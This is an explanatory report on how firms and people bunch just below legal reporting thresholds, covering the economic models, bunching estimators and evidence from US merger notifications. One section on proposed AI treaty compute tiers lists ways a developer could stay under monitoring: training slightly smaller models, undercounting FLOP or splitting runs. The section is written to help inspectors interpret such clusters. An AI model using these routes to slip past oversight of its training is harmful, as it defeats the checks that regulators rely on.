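# Bunching of mergers, firms and AI training runs just below reporting thresholds

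## Why activity gathers just below a legal threshold

Many legal duties start at a fixed size. A British business must register for value added tax (VAT, a sales tax that firms collect for the government) once its twelve-month turnover passes £90,000, according to ICAEW's *HMRC reminds businesses to register for VAT* (2026). An American bank must report to the government when a customer deals in more than $10,000 of cash. Large companies must notify competition authorities before they merge, and French firms take on extra obligations when they reach 50 employees.

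People and firms notice these thresholds and adjust, which leads to bunching, where more cases fall just below the threshold than the surrounding sizes would lead one to expect. For example, Tax Policy Associates' *Is VAT stopping 26,000 businesses from growing?* (2023) plotted the number of UK businesses in each £1,000 band of turnover for 2018–19, when the VAT threshold was £85,000. About 8,650 sole traders had a turnover between £84,000 and £85,000, compared with about 2,950 in the next band up. The work of a plumber or hairdresser doesn't change at £85,000, so it's hard to see what other than the tax could explain the drop. In France, Gourio and Roys's *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2012) describes "many firms with exactly 49 employees".

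### Reporting duties, taxes and bans

A reporting threshold is a size above which somebody must notify an authority of an activity, though the activity stays lawful. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a survey of jumps in tax systems, gives the example of Schedule M-3, a form that American corporations with more than $10 million of assets must attach to their tax return. The form reconciles the profit in their financial accounts with the profit they declare for tax. Filing it doesn't by itself raise a company's tax bill, but it means more work and gives the tax authority a better look at the books.

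A reporting duty creates different incentives from a ban or a tax. Law-abiding actors stay under the limit of a ban, so a cluster just below it may reflect nothing more than compliance. A tax usually takes more money as the activity grows. A reporting duty imposes roughly the same burden whether the activity is slightly or far above the threshold: some staff time, some delay, some loss of secrecy, and a chance that the authority will object to what is reported.

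Kaplow (2013), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes*, builds this difference into a model of regulated firms. Complying costs each firm a fixed amount plus an amount for every unit it produces. The per-unit cost affects a firm's output much as a tax would, because it makes every extra unit more expensive. The fixed cost gives a firm that has already decided to comply no reason to produce less, and nearly all the cost of a reporting duty is fixed.

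Laws often impose both paperwork and other obligations at the same threshold. A business that registers for VAT has to file returns and charge VAT. In one worked example from Tax Policy Associates, a restaurant with £100,000 of turnover owes about £10,000 after reclaiming the VAT on its ingredients and rent. The organisation thinks this cash cost matters much more than the paperwork. Bunching below the VAT threshold is therefore good evidence that businesses react to thresholds, but weak evidence of how they would react to one that only required a form.

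The main reason not to make every firm report is that filing has a fixed cost, while the harm that the authority worries about tends to grow with the firm's size. If a filing takes an accountant a week at a tiny firm, it takes about a week at a huge one too. Filing is therefore worthwhile only above a certain size. In Kaplow's model, when it's best to regulate only some firms, those firms are always the more productive ones, which are also the bigger ones.

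When inflation lowers a threshold in real terms, it also adds to the authority's workload. The US Treasury set its threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress. If it had, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies looked at only a small percentage of the reports that banks filed. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher bank reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

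Kaplow points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm because they're exempt, and that the exemption shifts harmful activity towards them. He cites work by Becker and Henderson suggesting that American production moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this worsened air quality.

### Notches and kinks

Economists distinguish two kinds of threshold. At a notch, the total cost jumps, so being slightly above is worse than being slightly below. At a kink, the cost starts rising at a different rate but does not jump.

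Shaviro (2010) illustrates a notch with a 10% income tax that applies only to people who earn $100,000 or more, but applies to all of their income. Someone who earns $99,999.99 pays nothing, and earning one more cent costs them $10,000. If the tax applied only to income above $100,000, the notch would become a kink, and each cent above $100,000 would cost a tenth of a cent in tax.

With the notch, no one benefits from earning between $100,000 and about $111,000 rather than just under $100,000. A person who earns $105,000 keeps $94,500, which is less than what someone who earned just under $100,000 keeps, and that person presumably worked less. If everyone noticed the notch and could adjust their income freely, no one would have an income in this range. With the kink, earning more always leaves a person with more, so no such range exists.

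*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) uses Pakistani tax records to compare notches, where the total tax bill jumps, with kinks, where only the marginal rate changes. Pakistan's income tax had a notch at every bracket boundary, and taxpayers crowded just below the boundaries, leaving gaps just above. In 2008 a reform let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one with kinks, which in effect turned each notch into a pair of kinks. The crowds and gaps at the old boundaries disappeared. Small crowds sometimes appeared at the new kinks, but they were not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the jump in the tax bill caused the crowding.

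Lawmakers can smooth out a notch in a tax. An $8,000 American credit for first-time home buyers originally cut off at an income of $75,000 for single people, and Congress later replaced the cutoff with a gradual phase-out. A reporting duty is much harder to smooth, because a company either files the form or doesn't. Slemrod uses the example of Schedule M-3 to argue that for rules of this type "notches are inevitable". An authority can require a short form at one size and a long form at a larger one, but that replaces one notch with two smaller ones.

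### What it costs to stop short

How big does the jump have to be before people bother to stay below it? A simple model gives a surprising answer.

Suppose somebody chooses the size x of a project. The project is worth A√x and costs p per unit of size, so the net gain is A√x − px. The square root represents diminishing returns, since a project four times as large is worth only twice as much.

With no threshold, the best size X is the one at which another unit adds as much value as it costs. At size x, another unit adds A/(2√x), so A/(2√X) = p and A = 2p√X. The net gain at X is therefore 2pX − pX = pX, which in this model happens to equal the planned spending.

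Now put a threshold T somewhere below X, and let crossing it add a fixed cost F. An actor who holds the project down to T has a net gain of 2p√(XT) − pT. Compared with the original plan, the loss is

pX − 2p√(XT) + pT = p(√X − √T)²

Dividing by the planned spending, pX, gives the loss as a share of it:

(1 − √(T/X))²

For a project with a planned budget of $100 million, the formula works out like this:

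| Cut in size | Loss as a share of planned spending | Loss on a $100 million plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% | $64,000 |
| 10% | 0.26% | $263,000 |
| 20% | 1.1% | $1.1 million |
| 50% | 8.6% | $8.6 million |

A small cut to a project loses the actor almost nothing, because the last few units were barely worth buying. These figures already account for the money the actor saves by building something smaller. Doubling a small cut roughly quadruples the loss. The same is true of Kaplow's firms. He writes that trimming output slightly from its most profitable level "reduces profits negligibly".

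The actor stays below the threshold whenever this loss is smaller than F. Solving for X, the planned size, shows that this happens when X lies between T and (√T + √(F/p))². If a project at the threshold costs $100 million and reporting costs $1 million, everyone who planned to spend between $100 million and $121 million cuts back to the threshold, while an actor with a $150 million plan pays the $1 million and proceeds at full size. That $121 million limit falls to about $106 million if reporting costs $100,000, and to about $102 million if it costs $10,000. So a light duty can move people who planned to land slightly above the threshold, but it has little effect on anyone else.

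The model therefore predicts a gap between $100 million and $121 million when reporting costs $1 million, with all the projects that would have fallen in the gap at $100 million instead. A kink, such as a 1% surcharge on spending above the threshold in place of the fixed cost, has a much smaller effect. Only projects planned at up to about $102 million shrink to the threshold. Larger projects shrink by about 2%, and no gap opens.

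This result does not depend much on the square root. If the project's value grows with the logarithm of its size, so that returns diminish faster, stopping 10% short costs 0.54% of planned spending instead of 0.26%, which is still very little. But the argument does require value to change smoothly with size. A bridge that stops 10% short of the far bank is worthless, so nobody would shorten one to avoid filing a form.

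The model also assumes that everyone pays attention, and many people don't. Kleven and Waseem studied Pakistani taxpayers in income ranges where earning slightly less would have left them with more money after tax. About 90% of the wage earners in those ranges stayed there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Some couldn't easily change their hours, and others seem not to have understood the tax schedule. Companies whose lawyers know exactly where a threshold lies probably fit the model better than these wage earners do, but that is a guess until it is checked against data on companies.

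A law can do good even when firms crowd just below its threshold. Kaplow shows that if the activity harms other people, firms that shrink to stay exempt also do less harm. In one case he describes, the threshold is so high that no firm ends up regulated, and the rule's entire benefit comes from firms that produce less to stay under it. But a firm that drops below the threshold also stops taking the precautions the rule requires, so each unit it still produces does more harm. Either effect can be larger, depending on the case.

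### Three ways of staying below

The model describes an actor who actually makes the project smaller, which is only one way to end up under a threshold. Tax Policy Associates gives examples of real reductions under VAT, such as contractors who stop working in February because they're about to reach the limit, and plumbers who don't take on an apprentice.

Another way is misreporting, where the actor declares a smaller size without changing the activity. A café that takes £95,000 in a year can leave £8,000 of cash out of its books and declare £87,000. On paper, it looks the same as a café that took only £87,000 because it closed early for the winter.

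The remaining way is splitting, where the actor divides one activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. A customer with $18,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Thursday. Each deposit is legal on its own, but US law prohibits splitting the cash to evade the report, which is known as structuring. People can also split property. In 2010 a part of Jerusalem taxed flats of up to 120 square metres at a lower rate per square metre than larger ones, so the annual tax jumped by about 1,680 shekels at 120 square metres. Slemrod repeats a story, which he calls anecdotal, that some people bought two adjoining flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them.

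These responses have different consequences. A real response reduces the activity, and the authority's figures are correct. Misreporting leaves the activity unchanged but makes the figures wrong. With splitting, each figure may be correct while the total is hidden. Researchers can't tell the three apart by counting cases on either side of the threshold, so they look for a second source of information.

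Kleven and Waseem could separate real changes in earnings from misreporting among wage earners in Pakistan, because employers there report wages separately. Income that somebody else reports is hard to fake, so they compared the bunching in employer-reported wages with the bunching in the taxable income that people declared for themselves. They concluded that about two-thirds of the response by wage earners was real. For British VAT, Tax Journal describes an October 2022 working paper which found that a firm's turnover growth slows by about 1 percentage point as it nears the threshold. Tax Policy Associates cites research from the same year when it says that firms are holding back their growth, not hiding income. Slower growth fits that explanation, but an owner who hid a bit more cash every year would also report slower growth, so the slowdown alone doesn't show which is happening.

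### The same question for AI training

Some proposals for international AI agreements would set thresholds of this sort for training models. A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains it further. Its size, called training compute, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. People write these numbers as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

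An agreement can prohibit training runs above a compute cap and require developers only to declare runs between that cap and a lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with roughly this structure. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, leave runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, and require approval and monitoring for runs in between, which is much stricter than requiring a declaration.

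Developers may keep their runs just below such a tier, and inspectors would need to know what they could conclude from a cluster of runs there. It seems that a developer could, at least in principle, stay below the tier by training a slightly smaller model, undercounting its FLOP, or dividing one run into several. If stopping 10% short costs a quarter of a percent of the budget, as in the model, a developer who values secrecy at all may prefer to stop short. But training may not behave like the smooth project in the model, and a developer racing a rival may care about the last 10% much more than the model's square root implies. No treaty of this kind is in force, so most of the evidence has to come from those who already face a reporting threshold, such as companies planning a merger.

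## How bunching is measured

Suppose a reporting duty starts at $100 million, and 70 projects in a register cost between $95 million and $100 million. Whether 70 is a lot depends on how many there would have been without the duty. Researchers can't observe that number, so they estimate it from projects too small or too large for the duty to have affected them.

The technique comes from research on income tax. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for clusters of American taxpayers at the incomes where the tax rate changes, and found weak or no evidence of clustering at many of those incomes. Later researchers measured clusters in Danish tax records by fitting a curve to the incomes further away. Kleven and Waseem extended that approach to the notches in Pakistan's income tax.

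### Estimating the excess

The researcher sorts the projects into bins of equal width, here $5 million, and sets aside a window around the threshold wide enough to include every project whose size the duty may have changed. In this example, the window runs from $95 million to $115 million. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the bins outside the window and extends it across the gap. The curve gives the counterfactual distribution, meaning the number of projects each bin would hold if there were no threshold.

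These invented counts fall on a straight line outside the window, to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Cost of project | Found | Counterfactual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85–90 million | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| $90–95 million | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| $95–100 million | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| $100–105 million | 38 | 48 | −10 |
| $105–110 million | 37 | 46 | −9 |
| $110–115 million | 43 | 44 | −1 |
| $115–120 million | 42 | 42 | 0 |
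| $120–125 million | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The excess mass is 20 projects, or 40% of the 50 expected. The missing mass, the shortfall above the threshold, is also 20, because in this example every extra project came from just above the threshold. The two can differ in real data. A company that splits a $196 million project into two of $98 million adds two projects just below the threshold and removes one from far above it, so the excess mass grows but the shortfall just above the threshold doesn't.

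Real counts don't fall on a straight line, so Kleven and Waseem fitted a polynomial:

count in bin j = β₀ + β₁z + β₂z² + … + βₚzᵖ + (a separate correction for each bin in the window) + error

Here z is the income in bin j. The corrections account for the counts inside the window, so the clustered bins don't affect the curve. Dropping the corrections then gives the counterfactual. For self-employed Pakistanis, Kleven and Waseem used a ninth-degree polynomial and bins of 100 rupees, a little over a dollar. The excess at most thresholds was between 16 and 44 times the number of people the curve predicted for a single bin.

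They calculated the standard error with a bootstrap. They drew at random from the gaps between the fitted curve and the actual count in each bin, added these to the curve to create a new set of counts, and repeated the whole estimate many times. The standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates. It reflects how well the curve fits the data outside the window, but not whether the curve is right inside it.

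The researcher also has to choose the window and the degree of the polynomial, and both can change the estimate. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public procurement in Colombia, includes a version in which the upper edge of the window moves outwards until the missing mass equals the excess. An excess that depends on one particular setting probably isn't real. In the Danish data, a small apparent cluster at a minor tax threshold faded towards zero as researchers raised the degree of the polynomial, while the cluster at the top tax threshold stayed.

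Published figures need careful reading because papers express the same excess in different units. In Colombia the thresholds vary between public bodies and from year to year, so *Discretion at the Margin* measures each purchase relative to the threshold that applied to it. It found 49,631 excess purchases below the small-purchase threshold, with a standard error of 2,076. That excess is 86% of the purchases found in the last five bins below the threshold, about 620% of the number expected in those bins, or 31 times the number expected in one bin. The 40% in the project example is a share of the expected number.

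The method works best when people can hit the threshold precisely. Shoppers aiming for a spending reward often can't, because they don't know the exact threshold or can't fully control what they spend. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) therefore models the whole distribution of spending as a mixture of overlapping groups, instead of looking for a sharp spike.

### How many cases it takes

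The 20 extra projects could also be luck. If projects arise independently of each other, the standard deviation of the count in a bin is the square root of the expected count. With 50 expected, that is about 7.1, so 70 is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected count. Chance would produce 70 or more about once in 230 tries.

In a register a tenth of the size, with 5 projects expected and 7 found, the excess is still 40%. But the standard deviation is 2.2, so the count is less than one standard deviation above the expected number. Chance would produce 7 or more projects about 24% of the time, so this excess is not enough to conclude that projects are bunching.

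If N is the expected count and e is the excess as a share of it, the excess in standard deviations is

eN / √N = e√N

For an excess to reach two standard errors, the expected number of cases N must be at least 4/e², where e is the excess as a fraction of N. A 40% excess needs 25 expected cases, a 20% excess needs 100 and a 10% excess needs 400.

These numbers are minimums because the count varies from period to period. If a threshold raises the count by 40% on average and 25 cases are expected without bunching, the count will be more than two standard deviations above the expected number only about half the time. A four-in-five chance of detecting the effect requires about 56 expected cases.

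The cases may not be independent either. If projects come in batches of four from the same company, the standard deviation doubles, and the excess of 20 falls from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.4. Repeated decisions cause a similar problem. A worker who turns down a raise to stay below a threshold may do the same next year, and a French firm that stops at 49 employees may stay there for a decade. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* notes that such cases accumulate over time, and that if everyone stayed there permanently, no cases would remain above the threshold for estimating the counterfactual.

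The curve itself may also be wrong. If c is its likely error as a share of the expected count, the excess in standard deviations becomes

eN / √(N + c²N²)

With 50 expected cases and a 10% error in that expected count, an excess of 20 cases is 2.3 standard deviations. With a 20% error it is 1.6, and even a million cases wouldn't raise it above 2 if the excess stayed at 40%, because the error grows in proportion to the expected count. More cases therefore help in a small register, while precision in a large one depends mostly on a better estimate of the distribution without the threshold.

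Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, simulated how the usual 95% confidence intervals perform when few cases are expected to move to a kink. With about 25 expected, the intervals contained the true strength of the response about 94% of the time. With 2 expected, this fell to between 85% and 87%, and with 0.2 expected, to less than 20%. When only 0.2 are expected, there are usually no cases at the threshold, so the formula gives an estimate of zero with an error of zero. Huang's alternative, which uses exact probabilities for the counts, contained the truth at least 99.5% of the time. But with only 2 expected cases, its intervals covered nearly the whole range of values Huang allowed, because so few cases reveal little about the response.

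### Testing for a jump

A simpler approach is to test whether the density, meaning the number of cases per unit of size, jumps at the threshold. McCrary (2007) developed this test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* to check an assumption used in evaluating programmes. Economists often estimate a programme's effect by comparing people just above its cutoff with people just below, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. That assumption fails if people choose which side they are on. For example, an American anti-discrimination law covers firms with 15 or more employees, so an owner who wants to discriminate might stop hiring at 14.

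McCrary's test groups observations into narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold. It fits a straight line to the bin heights on each side, giving the most weight to the bins nearest the threshold, and uses the lines to estimate the density just above and just below it. The result is the logarithm of the density just above minus the logarithm of the density just below. In the project example, this is roughly ln(38/70) = −0.61, so the density just above the threshold is about 54% of the density just below.

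The approximate standard error is

√(4.8 × (1/N₊ + 1/N₋))

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of cases within the range that the lines use on each side. With a range of $5 million, these are 38 and 70, and the standard error is 0.44. The jump is then only 1.4 standard errors, even though the excess was 2.8 standard deviations. The test is less sensitive here because it estimates the density at a single point and assumes nothing about how the two sides join up. That independence is also its main advantage, since the researcher doesn't need to invent a counterfactual for the window.

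McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where nobody should be able to arrange a narrow win, and found no significant jump at a tied vote. He also applied it to House members' votes on bills, where members can bargain and see how others voted, and found strong evidence of sorting around the share of votes needed to pass.

The test can miss manipulation that moves people across the threshold in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers who lower some students' marks so that they have to attend summer school, and raise the marks of an equal number so that they don't. The density stays smooth even though the teachers have sorted the students.

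A test may also fail to find a jump because there is too little data. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests on data from 36 publications, and in over 44% of them could not rule out a jump of 50%.

### Ruling out coincidence

Even a large and statistically solid cluster may have nothing to do with the law. The most common other cause is round numbers, which both legislators and people filling in forms tend to choose. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in whole thousands of rupees. Kleven and Waseem found a spike at 250,000 rupees, where no threshold existed. Spikes were largest at incomes that were round by both the year and the month, such as 240,000 rupees, or 20,000 a month. To correct for this, they measured the spikes at similar round numbers with no threshold and allowed for spikes of that size at the thresholds. They also ran the analysis separately on people who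 didn't round. For the full sample, the correction didn't work well at low incomes, because the roundest numbers there were all thresholds.

A moving threshold gives better evidence than a fixed one, because round numbers and old habits can't easily explain a cluster that moves with the threshold. Denmark's top tax threshold moved every year between 1994 and 2001, and the cluster of wage earners followed it. The threshold rose faster than inflation between 1997 and 2001, and in 2001 the cluster was at the new threshold, not at the 1997 threshold adjusted for inflation or wage growth.

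Researchers also run placebo tests, which look for bunching where the rule doesn't apply. One version repeats the estimate at false thresholds. If a researcher tries 19 of them and the real threshold has the largest excess of the 20, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. If several false thresholds also have an excess of 40%, then a 40% excess at the real one is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

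Another version looks at people or firms that are exempt from the rule. A cluster among them suggests a cause other than the rule, but the rule can also affect exempt groups indirectly. For example, if employers design standard jobs to pay just under a tax threshold, workers who aren't subject to the tax will end up in those jobs too. Subtracting the exempt group's cluster would then underestimate the rule's effect.

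In *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, Goff (2022) checked 27 published papers and found that two thirds included a comparison distribution, such as incomes from before a reform.

Bunching that passes all of these checks shows that people respond to the threshold, but not necessarily to the burden it imposes. Seibold found that retirements in Germany spike at the ages the pension system labels as the early or normal retirement age, and that financial incentives don't fully explain these spikes. People seem to treat the official age as a recommendation. Companies could similarly bunch at a reporting threshold if they come to see it as the size of a normal project.

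### How strong is the response?

Policymakers usually want to know how burdensome companies find a duty, because that would help predict how companies would react to a stricter one. In Saez's models, bunching at a kink is proportional to the elasticity of income, which measures how strongly people's income responds to a change in the tax rate. So a researcher can apparently estimate the strength of the response from the size of the cluster.

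In the project example, where the threshold creates a notch, the counterfactual has 48 projects in the first $5 million above the threshold, or 9.6 per $1 million. If every company that planned to spend slightly over $100 million cut back, the 20 extra projects came from the first $2.1 million or so above the threshold, and the largest had a planned budget of about $102.1 million. In the square-root model of project value used earlier, cutting that project to $100 million would cost the company about $11,000, which is the estimated cost of reporting.

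But if only one company in five pays attention to the threshold, the same cluster of 20 projects must have come from a group of 100. A group that large fills a strip almost $11 million wide, which raises the estimated cost of reporting to about $270,000.

Kleven and Waseem use the missing mass to tell such cases apart. If everyone responds, the first $2.1 million above the threshold should be empty. If one in five responds, the shortfall should be about 20% over a much wider range, as in the table. Kleven and Waseem also measure the share of taxpayers who stayed at incomes where earning less would have left them with more money. From this share, they estimate that without inattention and other obstacles, bunching would have been about 10 times larger among wage earners and 2 to 5 times larger among the self-employed.

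A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes the curve correctly estimates how many projects would have been just above the threshold. That number can't be observed, because those are the projects that moved. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, by Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, shows that if the unseen distribution could have any shape, the elasticity can't be inferred from the amount of bunching at a kink or notch. Many projects near the threshold that barely respond can produce the same cluster as a few that respond strongly.

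More data doesn't solve this. Huang constructs two populations at a kink with different elasticities and exactly the same observed distribution, above and below the threshold as well as at it. One has an even spread of incomes and the other has a dip in the stretch that nobody can see. In the simplest case, the error in the best possible estimate is roughly proportional to

1/√(nd) + dˢ

Here n is the number of cases, d is the size of the change in incentives and s describes how smooth the unseen distribution is. More cases shrink the first term but not the second. A bigger change in incentives helps by moving more people, but it also widens the unseen stretch.

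*Bunching at the Kink*, by Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf, studies how patients' annual spending bunches around a gap in American drug insurance for the elderly. Several economic models reproduced this bunching but made very different predictions about how spending would change under other insurance contracts.

Defenders of the method reply that nobody considers every shape plausible for the unseen distribution. *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs* (2024) shows that the method can give an exact answer if the distribution is analytic, which roughly means so smooth that any stretch of it determines the rest. That's a strong assumption, and data on one side of a threshold can't confirm it.

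Weaker assumptions, such as a limit on how steeply the distribution can rise or fall, give a range of estimates instead of a single one. In the project example, suppose the true counterfactual just above the threshold is between 30 and 60 projects per bin, and that everyone responds. The estimated cost of reporting is then between about $7,000 and $27,000. The twofold range in the counterfactual produces a roughly fourfold range in the cost, but this is still much better than having no estimate.

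Goff assumes that the logarithms of the share of cases below each size and of the share above it both bend downwards as size increases. Most common bell-shaped distributions satisfy this. The assumption gives an upper and a lower limit on the average response, provided that the people who respond do so in similar enough ways. To check whether it holds, Goff looks at places or years without the threshold, such as incomes before 1975 for an American tax credit introduced that year. The assumption held in most of the 27 papers, and the failures were mainly in studies of things other than money.

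The objection weakens the count itself much less. Estimating that about 20 projects moved below the threshold only requires the distribution to be reasonably smooth near it, and Goff accepts that bunching is then compelling evidence of some response. Some policy questions can also be answered without the elasticity. Moore shows that the effect on revenue of moving a tax threshold can be worked out from the distribution of incomes before the change. Predicting what would happen if the duty became twice as burdensome does require the elasticity, and an estimate from a single cluster depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions.

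## Mergers below the US notification threshold

US mergers provide some of the best evidence on how companies respond to a reporting threshold. Congress more than tripled the US merger threshold in 2001, and it has changed almost every year since 2005. Researchers can therefore compare deals of the same size that companies had to report in one year but not in another.

The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but it didn't originally require companies to report mergers to the government in advance. The authorities learned about many deals from the newspapers, and by then the companies had often combined their operations. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge took 17 years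 and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

### How the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before they complete a large merger or acquisition. The buyer and the seller each file a form and usually have to wait 30 days before closing the deal. If one of the agencies wants to know more, it sends a "second request" for documents, and the companies usually can't close until 30 days after they have both complied. The agency can then sue to block the deal, negotiate changes or let it go ahead. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies reported 2,006 transactions in the year to September 2025, and the agencies sent second requests in 41 cases.

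The threshold rose to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026 (Greenfield, Schneider and colleagues, *2026 HSR Threshold*, 2026). A deal needs a filing only if it is worth more than that, according to the FTC's *Steps for Determining Whether an HSR Filing is Required*. If the deal is worth $535.5 million or less, the companies must also be large enough. This generally means that one has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million, under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies doesn't matter. Some kinds of deal, such as purchases of hotels without casinos, are always exempt.

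The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act affects only "reportability", as Wollmann writes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), and doesn't make any merger illegal. The Clayton Act covers mergers of any size, and the agencies can challenge a deal that nobody had to report, even after it has closed, but they rarely do. Only 2 of their 18 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025 concerned unreported deals, although the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) puts reportable deals at 15 to 20% of American deal activity. Some of this gap must come from size, since the agencies have more reason to worry about the largest companies.

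Filing is cheap for most companies. The fee is $35,000 for a deal under $189.6 million, and the FTC estimated that the standard form takes 37 hours to prepare. The agency introduced a longer form in 2025, but a federal court struck it down in February 2026. But Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024) report in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* that a second request typically costs $2 million to $9 million and lasts six months, and that about three quarters lead to an order to abandon the deal or sell off important assets.

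In fiscal year 2025, about 2.1% of reported deals received a second request. At that rate, the risk of a second request adds between $42,000 and $190,000 to the expected cost of filing, and the total expected cost is still under 0.2% of the price of a $134 million company. A few companies, such as two competitors in a small market, face a much higher risk and could also lose the merger.

### What happened when the threshold rose

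Howell writes in *Why premerger review needed reform, and still does* that advocates of the Act expected about 150 filings a year. By 2000 the agencies were examining most American mergers. The original rules exempted a deal if the smaller company had less than $10 million in assets and the price was under $15 million, which Wollmann treats as an effective threshold of $10 million to $15 million. Neither figure rose with inflation. In February 2001 the threshold rose to $50 million, and the FTC (2001) predicted a "dramatic decline" in filings. Since 2005 the threshold has followed the growth of the national economy.

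Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to find out what companies do when they no longer have to report. He compared deals that became exempt in 2001, which he calls newly exempt, with larger deals that companies had to report both before and after. These are the yearly averages from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018):

| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
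|---|---|---|
| Notifications of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Notifications of larger deals | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of larger deals | 286 | 250 |
| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Larger mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell by more than 90%. The agencies kept investigating a little under a fifth of the larger deals, while their rate for the newly exempt ones dropped from 7.5% to about 0.75%. The count of 12 investigations is approximate, because Wollmann could see only the Justice Department's investigations of unreported deals and doubled that number to allow for the FTC's, but no plausible correction would bring it close to 160.

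The table also shows that the total number of mergers fell in both groups, so the exemption didn't cause a general boom. The agencies object mostly to mergers between competitors, so if the prospect of an investigation had been deterring companies, removing the duty to report should encourage these mergers more than others. Wollmann therefore compared mergers between companies in the same detailed industry category, which he counted as competitors, with all other mergers.

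Mergers between competitors and other mergers followed similar trends before 2001. Afterwards, mergers between competitors rose relative to the others among newly exempt deals, but not among larger ones. Wollmann estimated that this added about 324 mergers between competitors a year. When he excluded deals worth more than $150 million, the relative rise was about 20% for newly exempt deals. For larger deals it was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

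Before 2001, the agencies blocked an average of only 13 mergers a year, counting deals of every size. If the estimate of 324 is right, the duty to report was preventing many more mergers than the agencies blocked, because competitors expected objections and didn't try to merge. Economists call this deterrence. It makes the number of blocked mergers, or of filings that led to nothing, a poor measure of how much a reporting duty achieves.

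Comparing competitors with non-competitors, and small deals with large ones, removes the effect of anything that hit all small deals or all mergers between competitors in 2001, but not the effect of something that hit only small mergers between competitors. The software industry was an obvious candidate, since it accounted for about 10% of these deals and had just been through the dot-com crash. When Wollmann dropped it, the estimate barely changed.

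The extra mergers Wollmann counted are not bunching, because they were spread across the whole exempt range. Two rivals who agreed a $20 million deal in 2003 had no reason to adjust the price, which was already $30 million under the threshold. A researcher who looked only for a cluster just below $50 million could have missed most of the extra mergers.

### The cluster just below the threshold

Wollmann had good reason not to look for a cluster of deals at the $50 million threshold. Companies often choose round prices. His data contain 293 deals at exactly $50,000,000, compared with between 5 and 10 in each of the nearby $100,000 bands he lists. There are also 200 deals at $45 million and 142 at $55 million, where there was no threshold. Deals at exactly $50 million were exempt, so the 293 deals would have looked like a large response to the Act even if it had no effect on prices.

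He also thought companies were unlikely to adjust their prices, since the Act forbids manipulating the value of a deal to avoid notification. Companies that fail to file risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) studied American deals from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40% more than expected just below the notification threshold. Because the threshold changed annually after 2005, they could distinguish this cluster from a preference for round prices. The 2005 threshold, for example, was about $53 million, a price that few companies would choose without a reason. They explain in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the cluster moved each year with the threshold. They found no cluster at the following year's threshold, which hadn't yet taken effect.

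They also ran a placebo test on hotels and real estate, which are always exempt from reporting, and found no cluster. But a test on two industries is less convincing than the yearly movement.

Deals between companies in the same industry were more likely to fall just under the threshold, particularly when the companies were in the same state or when a few firms dominated the industry. These are the deals for which reporting would have been riskiest. Competitors would have little reason to bunch more than other companies if they were only trying to avoid a $35,000 fee and some paperwork.

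The 40% figure is a share of the deals expected just below the threshold, which are a small part of the market. It is not the share of companies that avoid reporting, or the share of mergers the Act should catch but misses. It also measures a different response from Wollmann's 324 extra mergers a year, and neither number can be calculated from the other.

### How a price gets under the threshold

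The price of a company is easier to adjust than the size of a project. In the square-root model used earlier, an actor who stops short of the planned size gives up something of value. If a buyer and a seller take $3 million off the price, the buyer gains what the seller gives up, so their combined gain is unchanged. They only need a way to compensate the seller that doesn't count as part of the price.

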